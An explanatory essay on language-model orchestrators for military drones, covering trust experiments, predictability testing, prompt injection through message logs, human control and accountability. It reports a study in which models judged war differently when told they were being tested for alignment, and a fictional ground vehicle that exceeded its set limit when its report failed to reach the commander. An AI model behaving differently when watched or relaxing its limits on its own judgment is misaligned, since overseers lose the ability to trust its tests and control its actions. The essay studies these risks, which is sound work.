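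Only one of these military studies used a humanlike machine, and it lasted three months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that was either a robot with a lifelike face or a person. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, and received written advice to minimise total deaths. About 48 percent of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 cadets with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the person). Nearly all of those who changed did so again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

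Several cadets who worked with the robot said they distrusted it on such questions. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Yet as a group, they shifted their answers about as much as cadets with a human adviser, which is a good reason not to measure reliance with a questionnaire. But the groups were small, and the result is compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group advised by a faceless computer and no group that reconsidered without advice, so it can't show how much of the shift was due to the robot's face, or even to having an adviser.

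### What conversation costs in attention

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested an assistant closer to the one at the river. Ten defence company employees with no military experience protected a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, guards and an emergency vehicle. A language model suggested the next step and answered typed questions. Each participant completed ten-minute sessions with and without the assistant, under a light load of five incidents and a heavy load of 14.

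| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents investigated, light load | 100% | 96% |
| Incidents investigated, heavy load | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Incidents resolved, heavy load | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Workload out of 100, light load | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| Workload out of 100, heavy load | 65.9 | 70.7 |

Under the heavy load, participants with the assistant investigated about two fewer incidents each, the only statistically significant difference the assistant made in the table. This may be because participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, according to eye tracking. They were mostly reading, since they asked it only about one substantial question per session. Their average trust score was 70 out of 100 under the light load and 52.5 under the heavy one.

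Operators also need to check an assistant's fluent answers. In the study, the site had one armed unit, but when a participant asked for more, the assistant replied that additional units were available. Price and colleagues used models that are now old and an interface they acknowledge was unrefined. A spoken assistant would leave the operator's eyes free, but the operator would still have to listen, and friendly remarks would take up time.

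### Teammates or tools

Designers disagree about whether to present such a system as a teammate or a tool. The best argument for presenting it as a teammate is that people already have good habits for working with one another. They ask what a colleague is doing, notice hesitation, and forgive an occasional mistake. An article in War on the Rocks notes that soldiers can usually read a nearby comrade's state of mind from gestures and facial expressions, cues that drones and digital assistants do not give. Humanlike signals could make a machine's condition easier to read.

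People can also die when operators rely on a system too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. If soldiers are as averse to software as the Israeli experiments suggest, a humanlike manner that makes them heed it might save lives.

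Those who prefer the word "tool" reply that "teammate" is misleading. Unlike a human teammate, a machine doesn't share the danger or want the mission to succeed, and it can't answer for a mistake. Who is legally responsible for its errors is a separate problem. The word may also encourage soldiers to defer to the machine. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that automation bias replaces judgement with deference, and that commanders develop judgement only through practice. Their argument is theoretical, and it applies to tools whether or not they talk. Calling people and AI a team also doesn't make them effective together. Lushenko cites studies in which the two did worse together than the better of them would have done alone.

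Designers can resolve much of the dispute by separating what a good teammate does from how one sounds. Drones can read back an order, ask which bridge the operator means and warn that they can't see the ford without having a name, a face or a cheerful tone. A well-timed question is itself a sign of intelligence, so it may still raise trust in everything else the drones report. But it also helps the operator catch errors, which a cheerful tone doesn't. Designers should therefore include the useful behaviors and leave out the personality, unless tests with soldiers show that it improves their decisions.

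### Slowing the conversation down

Commercial developers want their chatbots to be easy to use, but DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* warns that this "frictionless" experience may lead people to accept AI output uncritically. DARPA's programme of the same name, FACT, explores software that would slow a conversation down when the stakes are high. The software would track what each side seems to be assuming, estimate the consequences of a proposed action, and challenge the user. In DARPA's examples, it asks "Have you explored other options?" or lists its own assumptions for the user to check.

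Malihe Alikhani, a computer scientist on the BECAREFUL project, told Northeastern University in *Large language models can lie to you* that people's conversations are full of "healthy frictions", such as confusion and disagreement, which language models lack. In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) propose adding friction by having the software ask a question, reveal an assumption or pause. They hypothesise that this would improve the software's model of the user and the success of the task. The project also covers misunderstandings caused by poor communications, as when jamming cut the clearance short.

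At the river, a useful challenge might be "This assumes the helicopters have left the valley. Have they?" A general question such as "Are you sure?" would take nearly as long and give the operator nothing to check. Operators would probably also learn to say yes without thinking.

The burden on operators depends on how often the software interrupts them. If an operator deals with 40 messages an hour and each challenge takes ten seconds, challenging every message would take nearly seven minutes, while challenging only the three that involve a boundary would take 30 seconds. The burden isn't only time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that making people think before they accept advice may reduce over-reliance but takes effort. Choosing the right three messages is also difficult. DARPA started the programme partly because no system could identify when and how to add friction.

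Software can state its uncertainty quickly. Saying "Probably the convoy, 60 percent" takes about two seconds longer than saying "the convoy", and experiments show that such wording can change how much people rely on a language model. It improves calibration only if the figure is accurate, so testers have to check the software in fog as well as in clear weather. A longer explanation, such as the transparency model calls for, may not help. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their joint decisions with it. In the Israeli study, the extra detail made personnel as willing to act on the software's information as on a human's, which helps only when the information is right.

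A plain machine voice would add no time. The evidence for using one is indirect and comes mainly from de Visser's finding that people lost trust in a computer faster than in humanlike advisers as the advice got worse. Losing trust quickly would help an operator whose drone's camera was icing over, but it could also lead an operator to abandon a sound system after one bad report. The experiments on robots' appearance suggest that the voice might make no difference if the words stayed the same. An army could test this by giving two groups of operators the same drones, messages and errors, with a warm voice for one group and a flat voice for the other. It could then count how many in each group noticed that the trucks had turned.

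## How freedom to interpret affects predictability and testing

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in a given situation. An operator who has seen the drones handle one diversion well still has to foresee what they will do at the next one. Drones that follow the order "watch the bridge" literally will always be at the bridge. If they act on the order's purpose instead, they may always try to protect the convoy, but their position will depend on where the trucks go, what the terrain allows and how the software interprets the order.

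### Predictable actions and predictable purposes

| Event | Literal drones | Interpreting drones |
|---|---|---|
| The trucks use the bridge | Film the bridge | Film the bridge |
| The trucks divert to the ford | Film the bridge | Warn the convoy leader, ask to pass Line Bravo, or follow the trucks as far as the line |
| The trucks turn back | Film the bridge | Go home, or keep watching in case the trucks return |

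An operator can predict everything the literal drones will do without knowing anything about the night's events. With the interpreting drones, the operator can predict the aim but has to guess the action. Which kind matters more depends on the person's role. The helicopter crews in the valley need to know where the drones will be, and knowing the drones' purpose doesn't help them. The convoy leader wants the crossing watched and cares much less about how the drones get into position.

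By design, mission command makes actions somewhat less predictable. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which applies Australian doctrine to robots, describes the central principle of mission orders as "what not how". In Shattuck's experiment, only about a third of the officers' responses matched what their commander expected, by the stricter count.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability by how well people can say in advance what a system will do, whether or not it does the right thing. By that definition, drones that film an empty bridge every time are perfectly predictable. Being able to predict the system's purpose also helps only if that purpose is the commander's. If the software sometimes infers that it should protect the convoy and sometimes that it should guard the bridge itself, the operator cannot predict its aim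 or its actions.

### What teammates and operators need to foresee

Gary Klein, the psychologist who collected American intent statements in the 1990s, later studied what people need from machines they work with. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, a 2004 paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues, argues that teams rely on mutual predictability. People can plan their own part of a shared job only if they can foresee what the others will do. A machine on the team therefore has to be reasonably predictable and to anticipate its teammates. For example, drones that expect the convoy leader to send a lookout to the ford won't report the lookout as an intruder.

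Klein and Woods's team also noticed that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable, a conflict that applies directly to machines that interpret orders. A companion chapter by Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, says that joint work depends on people being able to foresee one another's attitudes as well as actions. A shared purpose can therefore make up for some uncertainty about actions, but teammates still need some idea of what each other will do.

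*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report on military AI from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that a system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A later summary, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), says that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the operator's capacity to understand the system and on the surroundings. For example, drones that are predictable to someone who has flown them over open country for a year could baffle a replacement using them in a town.

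Spazian and colleagues distinguish a system's autonomy, its freedom to choose how to achieve its goals, from its intelligence, its ability to work out the best way to achieve them. People decide how much freedom to give a machine, so a more intelligent machine isn't automatically more autonomous. An army could use a very capable language model to understand an order and still limit the drones to three responses.

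Spazian and colleagues also warn that autonomous systems can interact in hidden ways, especially in swarms. Suppose two drones lose contact with each other as the trucks turn. Each works out that one drone should follow the trucks as far as Line Bravo while the other keeps the bridge in view. Both might follow the trucks, or both might stay. The operator can predict their shared purpose but not where either drone will be.

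### Ten wordings of one order

An army can measure part of this problem by giving the software one order in ten wordings and counting how many different plans it produces. The wordings might include "Watch the bridge until the convoy is over the river" and "Keep the bridge in view until the trucks have got across the river". Everything else, such as the map and the weather, stays the same.

Suppose seven wordings produce Plan A, in which the drones take turns watching the road bridge. Two produce Plan B, in which two drones watch it together. One produces Plan C, in which the drones watch the railway bridge. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of results is, puts this in one number:

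H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of wordings that lead to plan i. For this 7–2–1 split, H is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.16 bits. With ten wordings, H can range from 0, if they all give the same plan, to 3.32 bits, if each gives a different one.

The same test can measure predictability of purpose if testers group the plans by aim. Plans A and B both watch the bridge the trucks will use, so the split becomes nine to one and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. A convoy leader would care about this figure, while a neighbouring unit would care about the figure for the ungrouped plans.

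A low score doesn't show that the plan is good, because drones that follow their orders literally and film an empty bridge score 0. Ten wordings are a small sample, so even if all ten produce the same plan, up to 26 percent of other wordings could produce a different one, at 95 percent confidence. Testers should also repeat each wording several times, since the software may give different plans for identical words.

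It is hard to write ten versions of an order that all mean the same thing. For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues generated paraphrases of instructions for robots and kept those that a language model judged equivalent. One of the researchers then reviewed 240 of them and judged that 78, or 32 percent, had changed the task. A tester who wrote "until the convoy has crossed it" in one version and "until the convoy is over the river" in another would be measuring the effect of a real difference in the order.

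### How much the wording matters to a robot

The same robot study found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can make a model fail much more often. It used OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, in a standard set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA had trained on exactly one wording per task. On one group of tasks, it succeeded 85.6 percent of the time with that wording and 47.6 percent with a paraphrase.

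Two stronger models lost much less, and only on the group of tasks they couldn't complete without the instruction. On the other tasks, they could tell what to do from the scene alone. This can mislead military testers. Drones over a river with one bridge might seem unaffected by wording simply because there is nothing else to watch.

The researchers tried to recover the loss by voting. At every step they gave the model three paraphrases and, of the three resulting actions, used the one closest to the other two. Success rose only to 53.2 percent, which they couldn't distinguish from the result with a single paraphrase. Voting reduces random errors but leaves errors that the wordings share. If every rewording sent a drone 100 metres too far north, with a random scatter of 40 metres, averaging four of them would halve the scatter but leave the 100-metre error.

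Training on varied wordings worked much better. After about an hour of extra training, the model did as well with a paraphrase as with the original instruction, and it still depended on the instruction to choose its task. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also treats consistency as a training goal, because reducing a model's randomness doesn't guarantee the same answer to equivalent prompts.

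Some variation remains even when the wording stays the same. One of the stronger models was supposed to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, but two runs from the same 500 starting positions ended differently in 4 percent of cases. Tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic when it was busy caused this.

### How much models vary in military decisions

No published experiment has given a drone orchestrator ten versions of one order. The closest military studies ask language models for advice in a crisis, which is a much broader and vaguer task than interpreting an order.

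In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models what a president should do in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 free-form answers at a time and used software to score how far each pair differed in meaning. Identical texts score 0, texts that differ only in synonyms score about 0.08, and texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning score about 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as differences in substance, and all five models exceeded that threshold. In a pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, one recommended sending no more troops for the time being and the other authorised flares and sound cannons against enemy vessels.

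Shrivastava and colleagues also wrote 20 equivalent versions of the question and set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The answers became more consistent but still differed more than a change of phrasing would explain. Answers also varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer sensible responses. An order to watch a bridge is narrower still, so a drone planner should vary less than these models did.

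Newer models' answers also vary between runs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, asking each model every question five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers reshuffled the options before each run, so order may explain some of the disagreement, although they found that position had only small effects on these questions.

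Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer all five times in 72 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for DeepSeek. But Gemini also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and five officers, or one officer asked on five different days, might not agree 43 percent of the time either.

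Other studies find more stability in models' general tendencies. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models differed greatly in how often they went to war, but all four did so more often, by 5 to 30 percentage points, in a world of several rival powers. *The Prompt War* (2025) ran 128 scenarios about military intervention 100 times each. Average willingness to intervene varied between models, but public support and the chance of victory were consistently among the main influences. Outside the military, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models' patterns of choice stayed much the same when researchers changed the temperature, the setting or the role.

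These findings are compatible because a model can respond to success and risk consistently on average and still answer any single question unreliably. An army buying a thousand drones can plan around averages, but the operator at the river has one convoy and needs to know what three drones will do at four o'clock.

### Why testing takes 3,000 clean trials

Suppose an army wants to show that the drones pass Line Bravo without permission on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want enough clean trials that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no more than a 5 percent chance of getting through:

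0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

They round this to 3,000, which is three divided by the failure rate. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 trials. At one flight a night, 3,000 flights take more than eight years, so most of the trials would have to happen in simulation.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one simulated night 3,000 times mostly tests how the software behaves on that night. If the software misinterprets "crossed", it may make the same mistake on every run or on none.

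Even 3,000 varied trials support a claim only about missions like the ones tested. If the trucks divert in 5 percent of them, there are 150 diversions, and following the rule in all 150 would rule out only failure rates above about 2 percent during diversions. Drones that break the rule once in every 150 diversions, on average, would still have better than a one-in-three chance of a perfect record. An army that wanted the 1-in-1,000 assurance for every combination of day or night, clear weather or fog, and a working or jammed radio would need eight sets of trials, or 24,000 in all.

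Freedom to interpret adds to the conditions testers have to cover. For drones that follow orders literally, testers have to vary the terrain, the weather and the faults. For drones that interpret orders, they also have to vary the wording, the reason behind each constraint, and the events that might make the assignment obsolete. Nobody can list all of these in advance. Drawing on a 2021 report by Holland Michel, Spazian and colleagues conclude that testing can't necessarily validate a complex system against every problem it might meet in a complex environment. When UNIDIR announced that report, it quoted Holland Michel calling autonomous systems' failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

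A model's performance can vary greatly with conditions. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models on military decisions and found that they did substantially worse in urban terrain than in open country or desert. Models small enough to run on portable equipment did badly in all but the simplest scenarios. A drone may have to rely on one of these small models when an enemy jams its connection to a data centre, so tests of a large model on a good connection would reveal little about how the drone behaves when jammed.

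Models may also act differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war in 32 scenarios. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Adding it reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it.

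Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and few real tests would be so obvious. But drones might respond to a subtler cue, such as a map of a familiar training area. If they asked permission more often there than they would in combat, their 3,000 clean trials would show only how they behave on exercises. Testers could check by running the same missions with and without signs of a test and comparing the plans.

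### Freestone's case against ordinary language

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Jamie Freestone argues that the problem lies in natural language (NL) itself and that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not". People developed natural language for dealing with allies and rivals, so it has room for vagueness, hints and lies, whereas engineers designed programming languages for a machine that does exactly what the programmer writes.

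Ambiguity is the first of three weaknesses. Freestone's example is a request to book a flight "next Wednesday, some time around 7". It is unclear whether the traveller means this week or next, and how close to seven the flight must be. Software has to settle both points before it can buy a ticket.

Ordinary language also depends on context. Freestone borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. If people are told that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants have tusks, they assume that Ralph has his own tusks and doesn't share one pair with every other elephant, though the two statements don't establish this. Soldiers use shared training and experience to fill similar gaps, which is how a scout knows to leave the villagers alone.

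The third weakness is specific to language models. Conventional software keeps instructions separate from data, so opening a document doesn't normally make the computer carry out what the document says. A language model receives its orders and its information as the same kind of text. If the convoy's message log includes the line "go straight to the ford", a person can tell it was meant for a driver, but a model might treat it as an order to the drones. An enemy who can get text into the model's input could exploit the same confusion. Freestone expects attackers to succeed against such systems at some point, and considers the risk greater when a model can act through other software.

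Freestone reviews several ways to reduce these risks and finds a cost in each.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only structured prompts | Less ambiguity | Loses the ease of plain speech, and attacks remain possible |
| Require a back-brief or questions | Exposes misunderstandings, and teaches users to give clearer orders | Slower, may turn away legitimate requests, and can't ensure that the machine does what it described |
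| Train operators | Clearer wording and more shared context | Strict formats are almost like learning to program |
| Train the model on military material | Better grasp of jargon and doctrine | The model needs access to sensitive data |
| Let the model keep learning from its user | Picks up unstated assumptions | It may forget older lessons |
| Freeze the model | More predictable output | Less able to adapt |

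Freestone recommends that the Australian Army use language models for low-stakes office work such as summaries and translation, and keep them out of battlefield decisions. This recommendation would exclude even the unarmed drones at the river, because their task is operational.

Programmers now routinely get working code by describing what they want to a language model. This weakens Freestone's argument, which treats decades of failed attempts to make computers accept plain English as evidence that the idea is unsound. The approach works partly because programmers can run the code, see what went wrong and ask again. An operator can do the same with a plan before launch, but not after a drone has flown into the helicopters' path.

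### How well the replies hold up

One response is to have the drones obey only orders that have been translated from the conversation into a formal command language, as the orchestrator challenge reportedly requires. Execution is then predictable, and text in the message log cannot command a drone directly. The translation can still vary, and Freestone warns that it may lose the commander's intent. But formal orders are easier to compare than paragraphs of advice, so the ten-wordings test works well on the translation.

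Formal languages also don't make up for what the operator forgets, as the mission chart for the bridge showed, and Freestone underrates this weakness. A programming language does force people to be explicit, as Freestone says, but only about the things its designers and users thought to include.

Asking the operator to confirm before the drones act makes variation much less harmful. Even if ten wordings of an order would have produced three different plans, the operator sees only one and can reject it. Once the operator approves the plan, ordinary software can store it and carry it out without running the language model again. Variation becomes a problem again when the drones have to make a new plan and nobody can confirm it. Freestone's objection is therefore strongest when the radio is jammed, which is also when armies most want machines to act on their own.

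Fixed limits help in that situation. If Line Bravo is set in the autopilot and the language model has no permission to change it, no wording or misplaced message can send a drone across. The helicopter crews then have the predictability they need, even if the drones' behaviour on the near side varies. Freestone also recommends strict permissions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models against military doctrine, proposes a separate checker that looks for rule breaches and refers doubtful cases to a person. The test found models better at spotting facts and stated constraints than at weighing competing values. A limit on position is the kind of stated constraint they handle better, while "leave the villagers undisturbed" still calls for judgement.

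With all three in place, the language model suggests a plan, other software restricts it, and a person approves it. For an unarmed reconnaissance flight, a complete ban then looks stricter than the argument requires. Freestone's caution seems justified for a system that interprets new orders and carries them out on its own, with no boundary outside the model's control.

Supporters can also point out that human subordinates misread intent, as Shattuck's officers did. Freestone agrees, citing the Charge of the Light Brigade, but argues that machines should make fewer such errors than people do. Freestone adds that people face punishment, feel guilt, and have defences against deception that a model lacks. Freestone predicts that people are harder to mislead than current models, but acknowledges that research hasn't compared the two directly.

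Copies of the same software can fail together, which is a better reason to demand more of machines. If five officers each had an independent 10 percent chance of misreading an order, all five would misread it once in 100,000 orders. Five drones running the same model, with the same error rate, could all misread it as often as once in ten. A commander who sends several scouts partly to guard against one scout's mistake would lose much of that protection if they all ran the same model.

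An army can run drone software through the same scenario 3,000 times with no memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a human officer. Once engineers find a mistake, they can correct it in every drone. But the correction changes the system that passed the tests. If engineers retrain the model to interpret "crossed" correctly, they have to check that it still interprets "do not pass" correctly, and an army that updates its drones every month will rarely have 3,000 trials of the version it is flying.

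## Who holds authority when the machine interprets the order

No test can cover every order the drones might receive, so armies also want a person to hold authority over what the drones do. An operator who states a purpose instead of flying a drone by hand leaves some decisions about its movements to software. Governments, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how many of these decisions a person can leave to software and still be in control.

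Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control" of weapons. *“New” Challenges for Future C2* (2025) traces the idea to the premises that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has not exercised that control. Nobody has settled what else "meaningful" requires. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, the United Nations group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

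### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A machine with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a person's command, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself, though a person can override it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) also describes control by design, in which rules make the machine reliable and predictable before anyone uses it. The same arrangements apply to an unarmed drone that has a reason to pass Line Bravo.

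| Arrangement | At Line Bravo | If an enemy jams the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The drone waits at the line until the operator says yes | It stays, and the convoy crosses unwatched |
| Supervision with a veto | The drone announces that it will cross, and goes unless the operator objects | It crosses, because no objection can reach it |
| Limits set in advance | The drone follows a rule such as "never before half past four" | It follows the same rule |

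A veto helps only if the operator has time to use it. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and announces its plan 300 metres from the line gives the operator 20 seconds to read the message, remember the helicopters and object. Limits set before launch work without a radio link, but somebody has to anticipate which ones will be needed.

Approval gives the operator more time, but not necessarily much influence. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Mysyshyn argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University write in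 Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time it requests approval. At the river, it might request permission to cross the line only after sending the other two drones too far away to help, leaving the operator to choose between the helicopters and the convoy.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control, with illustrative weights. It rates a state's ability to understand a system (0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit its decisions afterwards (0.10). An override that depends on a link that may fail earns 0.5 out of 1. If the river drones also earned 0.5 for understanding and prediction, and 1 for time and audit, they would score 0.60. But a system that nobody could stop would score 0.70 with full marks for everything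 else, so an army using such a score would also need a minimum for each part.

The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* discusses a different test, in which the system's behaviour must change with a person's moral reasons for acting. If the helicopters left and the operator no longer had a reason to keep the drones back, drones under meaningful control would behave differently. Drones with a fixed boundary can pass this test only if a person can move the boundary.

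### Directives signed before the mission

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way to set limits in advance. Devitt notes that some machines, such as missile defences, act faster than people can follow. Others, such as a vehicle crossing the deep ocean, do so little for so long that the people watching stop paying attention. Devitt asks whether a commander can take responsibility for such machines by making the important decisions beforehand.

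An "advance control directive" would apply to a machine when people can't intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations that slow down fast machines and speed up slow ones so that a person can judge each decision. It would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, list the authorised missions, and record the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also cover legal obligations, safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, record-keeping, and who is responsible for which functions.

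A directive for the river might authorise the drones to watch either crossing from the near side, forbid them to pass Line Bravo before half past four, and name the officer who can lift that limit. Devitt expects directives like this to be longer than orders to people, which leave room for interpretation, because a directive has to authorise many more options explicitly.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a lot of evidence that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that are hard to plan for. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind or deviate from its authorised actions. This is plausible for software that picks from a fixed list, but less so for a language model, which has to interpret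 the directive and could misread it. Preventing a machine from deviating would also prevent it from showing disciplined initiative.

The medical comparison is more useful on consent. Patients who were given misleading information about a treatment have not validly agreed to it. Devitt argues that a commander who knows only some of the relevant facts about a machine likewise can't take moral responsibility for what it does, so an army could not make an officer answerable just by getting a signature. Australia has not adopted the proposal, and Devitt leaves its legal form to others.

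### Machines as subordinates

The 2026 chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and colleagues, uses Devitt's phrase for a different idea, abbreviated MHC1. They propose treating a machine as a subordinate that acts freely within its commander's intent. In their view, "control" implies close supervision, which an enemy can break by jamming communications. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command. Each robot would have the equivalent of a rank, showing which missions it suits and how much initiative it may take.

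In their fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

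Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which normally stops at the set limits. The order can be read as using the 5 percent to restrict the vehicle's route, in which case the vehicle broke a limit, or only to trigger a report. Approval afterwards doesn't change who decided at the time. If the soldier had died on the longer route, the commander could have said that nobody had authorised it. The detour is easy to forgive because most of the risk fell on the patient it was meant to save. A drone that reasoned the same way at Line Bravo would put helicopter crews at risk, and its order might not mention them.

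The chapter also revises Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission command principles can apply to machines. Bunker answered "yes and no" for commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three to "yes", provided that initiative is bounded. They keep Bunker's "no" for mutual trust, because a machine can't trust a person back. Much of their support for the changes comes from the fictional vehicle, which behaves well because they wrote it that way. An army that followed Devitt would build a machine that keeps to its limits when the link fails, while one that followed Hepworth and colleagues might let the machine relax those limits.

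### Writing authority into the software

Annett and Giordano want to build human preferences into the software so that they shape every automated decision, instead of stopping the machine to ask. They call this synthesized command and control, or SYNTHComm, and describe it in terms borrowed from signal processing. Things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, have a low frequency *f*, while quick reactions to events have a high one. A weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part of the machine's activity A(*f*) to produce its actual behaviour S(*f*). The natural formula is:

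S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

If W is 1 for protecting the convoy and 0.2 for sudden changes of position, the drones will keep protecting the convoy without following every turn the trucks make.

That is a sensible aim, but the proposal doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision. It also uses S(*f*) for the machine's behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in a caption. The scheme handles boundaries badly because a drone either crosses Line Bravo or doesn't, so a 20 percent setting makes no sense. If the line is only a weight, other factors can override it, just as they can override the 40-point penalty for crossing it.

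SYNTHComm would also move authority from the operator to whoever sets the weights. Annett and Giordano accept this and extend responsibility to the design that produces each decision. An army would then need a record of who chose the weights and why, much like one of Devitt's directives.

### Who answers for a vague order

A machine can't be punished, and trying to punish it would not deter other machines or satisfy its victims, so critics worry that nobody will answer for its choices. Hepworth and colleagues reject this "accountability gap" because people always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment. An investigator will always find a person behind those decisions, but that person may not deserve the blame. On Devitt's account, people are morally responsible only if they decided freely, understood the situation, were capable of making the decision, and could reasonably foresee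 the consequences. A machine's actions become harder to foresee as it gets more freedom to interpret orders.

Suppose an operator says "keep the convoy safe", and a drone crosses Line Bravo and nearly hits a helicopter. The operator never ordered it to cross. The commander left the details to the operator, and the developer can point out that the order didn't forbid crossing. An article in Just Security argues that human control is spread across design, command and operation, so no single actor bears all the responsibility. This is accurate, but unless the army records each person's share beforehand, everyone can blame someone else. Devitt warns of the opposite problem, the "moral crumple zone", in which a soldier with little real influence over a system takes the blame for it.

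Devitt compares this with proposed Australian rules for self-driving cars. The company that made the software would be liable while the car drives itself, and the driver would be after taking over. A vague order has no such handover, because the operator and the software both shape the action throughout. A log could record what the operator stated, what the software filled in, and which additions the operator saw and confirmed. The people who designed the software and approved it for use would then be mainly responsible for any assumption it never displayed.

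### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. These weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, apart from listed exceptions such as some defences against incoming attacks.

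The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The policy exempts unarmed platforms, including the river drones. If the drones were armed, the rule would favour stopping to ask over relaxing a limit, as the fictional ground vehicle did. But the directive doesn't specify whose intentions prevail when the commander and operator want different things. It also requires a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms take it substantially beyond what officials approved. This could affect an army that keeps retraining the model that interprets its orders.

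Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, reports that US delegates at the United Nations called "meaningful human control" ambiguous and argued that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This standard suits a machine that acts on a commander's intent, but it is weakest when an order is vague, because the operator may never have formed an intention about the situation that arises.

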